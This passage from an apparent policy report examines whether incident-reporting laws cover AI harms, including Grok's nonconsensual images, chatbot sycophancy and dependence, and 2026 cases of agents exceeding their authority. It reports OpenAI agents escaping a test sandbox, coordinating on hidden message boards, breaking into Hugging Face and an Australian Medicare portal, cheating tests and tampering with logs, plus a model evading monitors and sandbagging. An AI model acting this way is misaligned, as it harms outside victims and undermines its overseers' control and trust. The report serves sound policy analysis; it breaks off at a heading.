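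Estimates of the total number differ. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Gomez and colleagues attribute the 6,700 figure to AI Forensics and describe it as the peak rate of nonconsensual images. It was Oh's average for a single day, and "sexually suggestive" may include images that their subjects wanted.

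OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident monitor, reports that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 that probably depicted minors. That averages more than 10,000 an hour, so either 6,700 an hour was not the peak or the two counts used different definitions.

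X received complaints early. On New Year's Day, a 23-year-old student found that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photograph of her with her boyfriend, removing him and then most of her clothes. According to The Star, she and her friends reported the images to X and never received a response. Grok's replies to victims sometimes included an apology and a promise to remove images that then stayed online. X's owner, Elon Musk, said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

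Victims, researchers and journalists informed the public. AI Forensics published its first findings on 5 January. Its later update, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that images of people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 percent of its sample by 13 and 14 January. However, the group found that Grok's separate website and app could produce more explicit pictures. It passed suspected images of minors to French regulators.

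Despite the scale, the four-question test again stops at the first question. Nobody broke into X, the photographs were already public, and the image tool worked. There was no breach of security and the original photographs were unchanged, although one could argue that undressing someone in a photograph unlawfully alters personal data. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok lacked safeguards because the company had removed them or never built them. If so, the cause was a product decision, which is even further from a security breach than an accident would be.

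### Existing duties to report content

Some laws require companies to report harmful content even when there has been no security breach. Under US federal law, online services that know of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that works with the police. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, requires hosting services to inform the police or courts when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

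These duties probably covered some of the Grok images. Many others would fall outside them, because a picture of an adult in a bikini is neither child abuse material nor a threat to life, even if she never agreed to it. The reports are also meant to help the police find a victim or an offender, so they concern a particular file or user. A company could report a hundred images and the people who requested them without explaining why its chatbot made them or how many similar requests it had fulfilled.

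### Investigations by privacy and platform regulators

Regulators can still investigate harmful outputs under privacy and platform laws by examining whether a company met obligations other than reporting. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which supervises X under the GDPR, opened an inquiry into the Grok images on 16 February. The inquiry concerns whether X processed personal data lawfully, built data protection into the product and assessed the risks beforehand. The commission's announcement does not mention Article 33, the duty to notify a breach. This is consistent with the result of the four-question test, although its list of articles is not exhaustive.

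The European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the DSA on 26 January. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one issue is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok functions that would have a critical effect on the platform's risks. This is the closest platform law comes to advance reporting, because the company must report when it is about to launch something risky, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

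The duty's weakness is that the platform makes the first judgment about what is risky. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok, even though it was part of X's own service or a related system. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The risk-assessment duties also apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the maker of a small companion app does not have to submit such a report.

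The UK communications regulator Ofcom began investigating X in January. By October, it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties on illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. The article also mentions findings reported by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualized images when users said explicitly that the subjects had not consented.

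An investigation differs from a notification in how the regulator learns of a problem. The Irish commission says it had been in contact with X "since media reports first emerged", so it depended on journalists, who depended on victims and outside researchers. Under a duty to notify, the company must report facts that nobody else may have. An investigation can go deeper, because the regulator can demand documents and impose a fine, but it covers a single company and can be slow. The DSA investigation was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

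The Grok case is fairly weak evidence that regulators need a new reporting duty, because the images appeared in public replies and anyone could count them. A notice from X on 1 January might have alerted regulators a few days earlier, which has some value when the tool is producing thousands of images an hour. Raine's case is stronger evidence, because no journalist could have read his conversations and no regulator could have investigated them while he was alive.

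Vergnolle also questions whether Europe needs new AI rules or better enforcement of existing ones. The EU has meanwhile added a rule banning AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect in early December 2026. At the same time, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The ban gives regulators clearer grounds for punishing the maker of a tool, but it does not by itself require a company to report that its chatbot has started making such images.

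### Harm without a date

Each Grok image appeared at a particular time, but manipulation and dependence may have no identifiable starting point. Suppose a woman talks to a companion app every night after a divorce. The app tells her that it understands her better than her friends do, and it sounds hurt when she says goodnight. Over eight months, she stops answering her friends' messages. No single reply caused the harm, and neither she nor the company could say what day it began.

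Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning a continuing harm across a large population with no clear start, no end and no single incident to isolate. Unlike a risk, a standing condition is already causing harm. It is difficult to fit into a reporting law, partly because it has no start date. Each conversation also looks too minor to report, and it may be impossible to say whether a particular user would have become isolated without the chatbot, even if a comparison of large groups showed that chatbot use made isolation more common.

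One set of escalation criteria tries to account for conversations that are minor individually by assessing related incidents together. If an event shares a cause with earlier ones, the severity of the whole group counts. Under this rule, both the Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots qualified for escalation, meaning a joint response by several countries. Neither case reached the required severity in any single category, but both reached the middle level in several. The severity scale had no rule for combining categories, so the result depended partly on judgment. The criteria were tested on only ten incidents by the team that designed them, so the test is better evidence of where a rule fails than of whether a particular rule works.

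Counting incidents together still leaves open when to report them. If a law treated widespread dependence on chatbots as a reportable incident, the trigger would always be met, and a regulator would learn nothing from the daily reports. The regulator would also learn nothing if the law ignored such dependence. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting unusual changes in the rate of harm, as some financial rules require for fraud.

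### How many users are affected

Only AI companies have the conversations needed to measure these conditions, and two have published estimates. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group had about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each, though the groups may overlap. Gomez and colleagues combine OpenAI's first two categories into a single figure of about 500,000 people, which understates the total.

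OpenAI defined the signs with clinicians' help and then looked for matching conversations. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the figures considerably. The estimates also describe users' states of mind and do not show that ChatGPT caused them. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will be in crisis in any week, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it. Identifying a behavioral failure would require knowing how often ChatGPT's replies made matters worse. OpenAI tested its models' replies to difficult conversations and reported improvements, but did not estimate how many users the replies had harmed.

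*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, looked more directly at the effect of conversations on users. It covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. An automated system classified the conversations by "disempowerment potential", so researchers did not have to read them individually. The term means the risk that a conversation would lead a user to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that was not really their own or act against their own values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's mistaken belief that people are persecuting him.

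Severe cases appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The study measured the potential for harm and did not follow users afterward, so it does not show how many people were harmed. The increase does not necessarily mean that Claude became worse, since people may have started to discuss more personal subjects with it.

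A regulator could not add these two sets of figures together or rank the companies by them, because one company counted users in a week, the other counted conversations, and they looked for different things. Both publications were also single studies that the companies chose to release, so a company that found an alarming increase the following year could decide not to publish it.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

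Some manipulation has a clear start date because it began when a company changed its product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Within days, users were posting replies in which it praised absurd business plans and supported a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published explanations on 29 April and 2 May.

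The second explanation had much of what a regulator would want in an incident report. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other results looked good, and it released the model. It said it would treat such problems as reasons to delay future releases. Anthropic's study later found a similar problem with ratings, which tended to be higher for conversations with more disempowerment potential.

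OpenAI had no legal duty to explain any of this. Even the broad reading of integrity, which best fits a faulty update, is doubtful here because OpenAI installed the version it intended to.

The episode shows that a company can disclose a behavioral failure, including its own mistakes, within days. But users had already made the problem public, so silence would have gained OpenAI little. The company also gave no estimate of how many people had acted on bad advice. Such disclosures appear to be uncommon. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 and found that AI developers and the organizations using their systems seldom disclosed them. The incidents came from a public repository, which would not include any that nobody had revealed, so the true disclosure rate is probably lower.

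### California's annual report on suicide referrals

California has gone further than the voluntary approach. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or business productivity. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it could cover a general chatbot such as ChatGPT even if most people use ChatGPT for homework or email.

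The operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, it must also submit an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that gives the number of crisis referrals the chatbot issued in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols. The report may not include personal information about users. The office publishes data from the report on its website.

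This duty covers ongoing problems better than the security-based regimes do, because an operator must report even if it cannot point to an incident. It is less useful for finding failures, because the operator counts only the times the safeguard worked. If a user writes that he wants to die and the chatbot misses it, the number stays the same. An operator that improves its detection will report more referrals and may look more dangerous than a careless competitor. Reporting is also slow. A conversation in January 2026 would not appear in the figures until at least July 2027, and then only as part of a total.

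An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report more relevant information. According to Built In, legislators removed a duty to report how often minors expressed suicidal thoughts and how often a suicide or an attempt followed. Operators would have struggled to supply the second number, because a company usually does not know what happens to a user who stops writing. The first would at least have shown how many children were at risk, whether or not the chatbot responded properly.

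The act lets anyone injured by a violation sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. This remedy makes sense when a chatbot fails to refer someone to a crisis line, but few people could show that a late annual report had injured them. The act sets no separate fine for failing to report.

### Adam's Law

A second California law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine and concerns children. It became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the official summary. From 1 July 2027, an operator must carry out and document a risk assessment before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The operator must also submit to independent child safety audits. The state Attorney General can obtain an audit report for cause and must keep it confidential.

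These records could reveal dangerous behavior before a child is hurt. An update like the one OpenAI withdrew in 2025 might count as a substantial modification, which would require the operator to assess it for harms to children before release. But the summary describes no duty to send the assessment to the state, so the Attorney General would usually need some reason to ask for an audit report, and the public would not see it.

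The law's requirement to notify parents comes closer to incident notification. *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release from the legislators who wrote the bill, says that an operator must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or if it knows that the child has self-harmed. The child's words or actions trigger this duty, and no security breach is necessary. If such a duty had existed in early 2025, and OpenAI's systems had recognized both Raine's age and the danger, his parents might have learned of the danger in time to help. However, the notice would go only to the family, so a regulator would not find out whether the same chatbot had failed other children.

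The press release also mentions an "incident reporting mechanism" under the Attorney General's oversight. Earlier versions of the bill suggest that this mechanism collects reports from the public, rather than from operators about their own failures. One California Legislature analysis describes a channel for third parties to report incidents to the operator. Another, of the April 2026 version, describes a channel for consumers to complain to the Attorney General. The official summary of the final law does not mention the mechanism.

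SB 1119 does not seem to replace the annual report on suicide referrals. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the bill amends the earlier law's section on the safety protocol and adds a new chapter, which leaves the section on annual reports unchanged.

### China's rules on human-like AI

Since July 2026, China has had rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules in December 2025. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, the draft required a human employee to take over the conversation and the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This requirement covered adults as well as children, unlike California's parental notice.

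The draft also required a provider to submit a safety assessment to the regulator's provincial branch when it launched such a service or when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The requirement applied whether or not the chatbot had harmed anyone.

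## Agents that act outside their authority

When an AI agent breaks into another organization's computers, security-based laws put any duty to report on the victim. The company that built the agent usually has no duty to report, even though it holds most of the evidence about what the agent was doing and why.

This division made sense when the attacker was a criminal, because the law could not rely on criminals to report themselves. An AI developer, however, is a known company that keeps detailed records. For many agents, these records include the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. The victim has only its own logs, which show what the intruder did on its machines.

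*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what a government would want to know after such an event, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agent had, whether it had fewer safeguards than the models the public uses, and whether the developer had seen similar behavior before. The victim cannot answer any of these questions.

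### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had informed law enforcement and was still checking whether the agent had reached customer data. It had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and could describe the intrusion step by step, but it did not know which model the agent ran on.

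The intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off and in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

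OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to itself until after Hugging Face had made it public. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security team to unusual activity on its research network. On 20 July the team asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the team had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

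Under the security-based reporting rules, Hugging Face was the main organization with anything to report. The GDPR would require it to notify an authority if the intruder had reached personal data, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. The SEC rule did not apply because Hugging Face's shares were not publicly traded, and CIRCIA was not yet in force. Even a complete notification from Hugging Face in the first days could not have named OpenAI.

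The agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, gaining administrator access to a cluster of its research computers by 19 July. OpenAI says the episode did not affect customer data or its products, which leaves little to report under the GDPR. The SEC rule covers accidents on a company's own systems, but OpenAI was not publicly traded either. In September, a Reuters story in The Standard reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. A publicly traded developer would have to decide whether an event like this was material to its investors, which is a different question from whether its agents are dangerous to others.

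The agents also used customers' accounts on four other online services. OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying the services' owners and had seen no sign of wider damage to the services. Most of them would have had nothing to report, because an agent had used a customer's exposed password without compromising the service.

JFrog makes the software that the agents exploited to reach the internet. If the same thing happened today, JFrog might have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the act's reporting duties have now started. The act requires that a malicious actor exploited the flaw, and it is unclear whether an agent trying to pass its developer's test counts as one.

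Whether the newer AI laws covered the incident is a separate question. Arnold and Llerena argue that the US state laws arguably did not.

### What the August reports established

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside groups published a report on the agents' behavior. OpenAI's report shows that the failure began about two months before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal software server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

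The people who later handled the security alerts did not know how significant this team's observations were. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to agents in a test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, investigators found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, removed the exposed credentials and told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

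The security team responded fairly well by security standards. It found the flaw, closed it and told the software's maker within about a day. But the agents' behavior was the larger problem, and closing one flaw did not stop them from looking for another. OpenAI had an established way to report the flaw to an outsider who needed to know, but no equivalent for the behavior. The public did not learn of the behavior until 21 July.

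The August reports also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July OpenAI had said that they were fixated on finding the test's solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed through cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the scoring system would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

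One agent noted in its chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face with someone else's credentials was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. The chain of thought matters for judging the risk because an agent that does not recognize a limit needs a different remedy from one that recognizes the limit and crosses it. Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs whether the agent recognized the limit.

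METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came from two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, and concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand the scoring system. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it and tried to tamper with logs.

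METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. But METR's access depended on OpenAI, which set the period under investigation at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the first signs in May and the agents' activity on a German website, which became public nine days later.

### Other cases in 2026

Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. Outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The site's moderator started deleting the pages in June, and the agents responded by creating backups. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a republished Reuters story, reports that the researchers discovered the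 activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. It cites two unnamed people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

Probably no one had a security-based duty to report this. DseWiki lets visitors edit its pages, so most of the agents' messages did not involve a break-in. The messages also showed attempts to tamper with the site itself, which one security researcher called attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident but the German case as a research finding. The company's own classification therefore affected whether outsiders heard about the German case.

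No US law required OpenAI to disclose the German case, according to Fortune (2026), though the EU's AI Act may have. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when it had arrived, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate without permission.

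Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests, with some of the breaches occurring as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to mistakes in how the company set up the tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September.

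The evidence about Google is weaker. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian regional news site bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, but it mentions this only as background and names no source.

OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau. OpenAI says it has notified affected organizations. California's Attorney General then subpoenaed OpenAI about its incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

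In March The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that an AI agent at Meta had posted technical advice on an internal forum without the permission of the engineer using it. A colleague followed the advice, and for almost two hours employees had access to company and user data that they were not supposed to see. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data. Because Meta had both the compromised data and the evidence about the agent, it could judge for itself whether the GDPR required a report.

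The table gives the dates for each case. "Unknown" means that no public account establishes the date.

| Case | Date of the act | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public knew | Security-based duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July; learned the source on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, under the GDPR, if the agents reached personal data and created a risk |
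| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI's email of 10 September, read on 11 September | 24 September | Apparently none; no evidence that the agent reached personal information |
| OpenAI agents, German website | 11 May–2 July | Unknown; reportedly weeks before 4 September | Moderator was deleting pages in June; when the site learned the source is unknown | 4 September | Apparently none, unless the agents reached personal data |
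| OpenAI agents, SEC and Census Bureau websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Late September | The agencies, to CISA, if the agents compromised a system |
| Anthropic models, three organizations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | The three organizations, depending on their location and data |
| Anthropic model, fourth case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September | The affected organization, depending on its location and data |
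| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The three companies, depending on their location and data |
| Agent at Meta | March | Within hours | Meta itself | March | Meta, under the GDPR, if the access put users at risk |

Hugging Face is the only outside organization in these cases known to have detected a break-in without help. Many dates are unknown because the developers chose what to publish and did not have to say publicly when they first knew.

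### The Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs Australia's national health insurance system, Medicare, had a separate website where researchers could look up statistics about medical services. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. When the website refused some of its requests, the agent broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

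Nobody at Services Australia noticed, and OpenAI found out only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review billions of past agent runs. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the events from documents later released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records or other personal information.

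The email arrived at 2:42 in the morning, and the agency's staff read it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, then informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the case until 19 September. When the minister's office asked whether anyone had contacted the institute, the agency's security chief replied that the team had concentrated on handling the case "from a cyber incident perspective".

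He also wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the agency's consent. Australians learned of the intrusion on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York. An organization that has suffered a break-in may want to fix the problem before attackers hear about it, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment. A law that relies on the victim to inform the public has to allow for both motives.

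#### The Notifiable Data Breaches scheme

Australia's main breach law is the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, part of the Privacy Act 1988 since February 2018. It covers most federal agencies and larger businesses. An organization must notify the people affected and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner of any "eligible data breach". An intrusion qualifies if someone gained unauthorized access to personal information the organization held, the access is likely to cause serious harm to at least one person, and the organization has not been able to prevent the harm.

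The Medicare case meets the unauthorized access part of the test for an eligible data breach. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent access and the agent had found a way around it. But an eligible data breach must also involve personal information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, which are not personal information. The minister was accordingly briefed on 18 September that the event had no regulatory implications. The conclusion might have been different if some of the non-public statistics had covered so few patients that a reader could work out who they were.

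If the agent had copied patient records, Services Australia would have had to report the breach because it held the information. OpenAI would have had copies in its own logs, but because it would have been the recipient of the stolen data, the scheme would not have required it to tell the commissioner how it got them.

#### Whether an agency can report what it has not noticed

An organization cannot report an intrusion it does not know about, and security-based laws allow for this. Under the Australian scheme, an organization has 30 days to assess a suspected eligible breach, starting when it becomes aware of reasonable grounds for suspicion. For Services Australia, that period would have started on 11 September at the earliest, twelve weeks after the intrusion. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline also runs from when the organization becomes aware of the breach. A regulator can penalize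 an organization for poor security if the organization should have noticed the intrusion earlier, but only if the regulator hears about it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed with the suggestion that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He was conceding a point under questioning, but the dates support it. The agency had logs, which its staff later reviewed, but nobody had found anything in them for twelve weeks.

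A duty on the developer would have worked sooner. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of becoming aware, the deadline would have passed by 15 August, 26 days before the email. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it would now notify people with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the message went to a technical inbox instead of a minister because staff had thought of the event as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He also said OpenAI now monitors training in real time and had informed New South Wales of a more recent hack within 48 hours.

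The New South Wales case suggests that a company can meet a short deadline voluntarily if it has the monitoring and wants to. But the promise came after a scandal, and Kwon said the company would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. Anthropic also told the inquiry that it would welcome a mandatory regime and would notify Australian authorities within days of detecting such a case. It had searched its records and found no intrusions into Australian government systems.

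A developer's duty to report would have had no effect between June and August, because OpenAI did not know either. It had the evidence in its records but had not looked for it. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review that uses its models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases. It has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search covers tests going back to November 2025. If a reporting duty starts only when a developer becomes aware, a company that does not search its records has less to report than one that does.

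Better detection by victims would help only partly. Kwon suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites, and a more alert agency might have caught the agent in June. But like Hugging Face, it would have known that someone had broken in, but not who or why.

The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of "AI-related cybersecurity incidents". A rule with that scope could cover the Medicare portal incident but miss the one on the German website, where the agents mostly posted messages on pages open to visitors. It would also miss a health chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice.

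### Failures with no outside victim

Many agents act outside their authority without harming anyone outside the company that runs them. An agent might ignore an instruction to stop, lie in a status report or hide its actions from a monitoring system. These events mostly occur in testing and internal use, where only the developer or the tester sees them.

The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one run in twelve. The agents acted on real systems and people, but an agent can break its tester's rules without compromising anyone's data or services, for example by emailing a stranger or opening an account on a public website. These results come from one institute's tests, which were designed to push models to their limits, so they do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

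METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in a report on frontier risks, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. Arnold and Llerena describe a milder example from METR's testing, in which a model asked to update a web application instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. OpenAI found a similar case in its training records. An agent asked to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score.

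The four-question test shows why none of this has to be reported under a security-based regime. A fake screenshot deceives the tester, but it fails the first question because the tester's data remain confidential, unaltered and available. An agent that deletes entries from a monitoring log comes closer to a reportable incident because it alters data on its developer's system. But the deletion would probably not be serious enough to report, since the log contains no personal information, the company's services keep running, and the only harm is that the developer knows less about its own agent.

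This is arguably the right result. Developers test models to find bad behavior, so a test that finds some has worked. Requiring reports of every failed test would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases and might discourage companies from testing. This argument is convincing for the fake screenshot, which was an attempt to cheat on a single task and affected no one else.

In May, the first agents at OpenAI to leave notes on the software server used credentials that OpenAI had given them to install software. Writing a file with those credentials did not exploit any flaw, so security law would have treated the notes as ordinary use of the server. The notes were the earliest sign that agents meant to work separately had started to cooperate, and they appeared about two months before agents from the same research program broke into Hugging Face.

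## Discoveries that a model is dangerous before any harm occurs

While a model is still running only on its developer's machines, the developer's tests can show that it is able to break into well-protected computers. There is no victim yet, and nobody's systems have failed. The model may also have no outside users, in which case laws that apply only once a product is on sale do not cover it.

A test result showing that a model is dangerous fails the first question of the four-question test for security-based reporting, because it does not compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anything. Even NIS2, which covers possible as well as actual harm, requires a report only once there is an incident. NIS2 and DORA let organizations report serious cyber threats voluntarily, and a model that can attack hardened systems might count as one, but neither law requires its developer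 to report it.

A finding may not have a clear date, because evaluators run many tests over days or weeks, the scores rise, and at some point people decide that the model is dangerous. In two cases from 2026, the developers decided that a model had dangerous hacking abilities and said so publicly.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

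On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to test the model with government agencies. Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra* reports that a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had briefed the administration voluntarily.

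OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate expert-led tests, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

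OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its advanced hacking abilities to selected testers. The Trump administration had reviewed the model before the release. The review was voluntary and could last up to 30 days, and the White House has not published the review's rules, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

On the day of the release, OpenAI also disclosed findings that received much less attention. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that most of these results came from such tests, and that in ordinary tests Astra broke security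 rules less often than its predecessor.

No US law required OpenAI to make the August announcement, the September designation or the briefing to the White House. California's frontier AI law required the company to publish a report on the model at release, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Without the voluntary steps, the public might have heard nothing about Astra's hacking abilities until the release on 3 September, almost four weeks after the first warning.

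OpenAI also said it was reporting the two previously unknown V8 flaws to the software's maintainers. This is ordinary vulnerability disclosure, and the Cyber Resilience Act would not have required it, because no malicious actor was exploiting the flaws. The maintainers could fix both flaws without learning how easily a model had found them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

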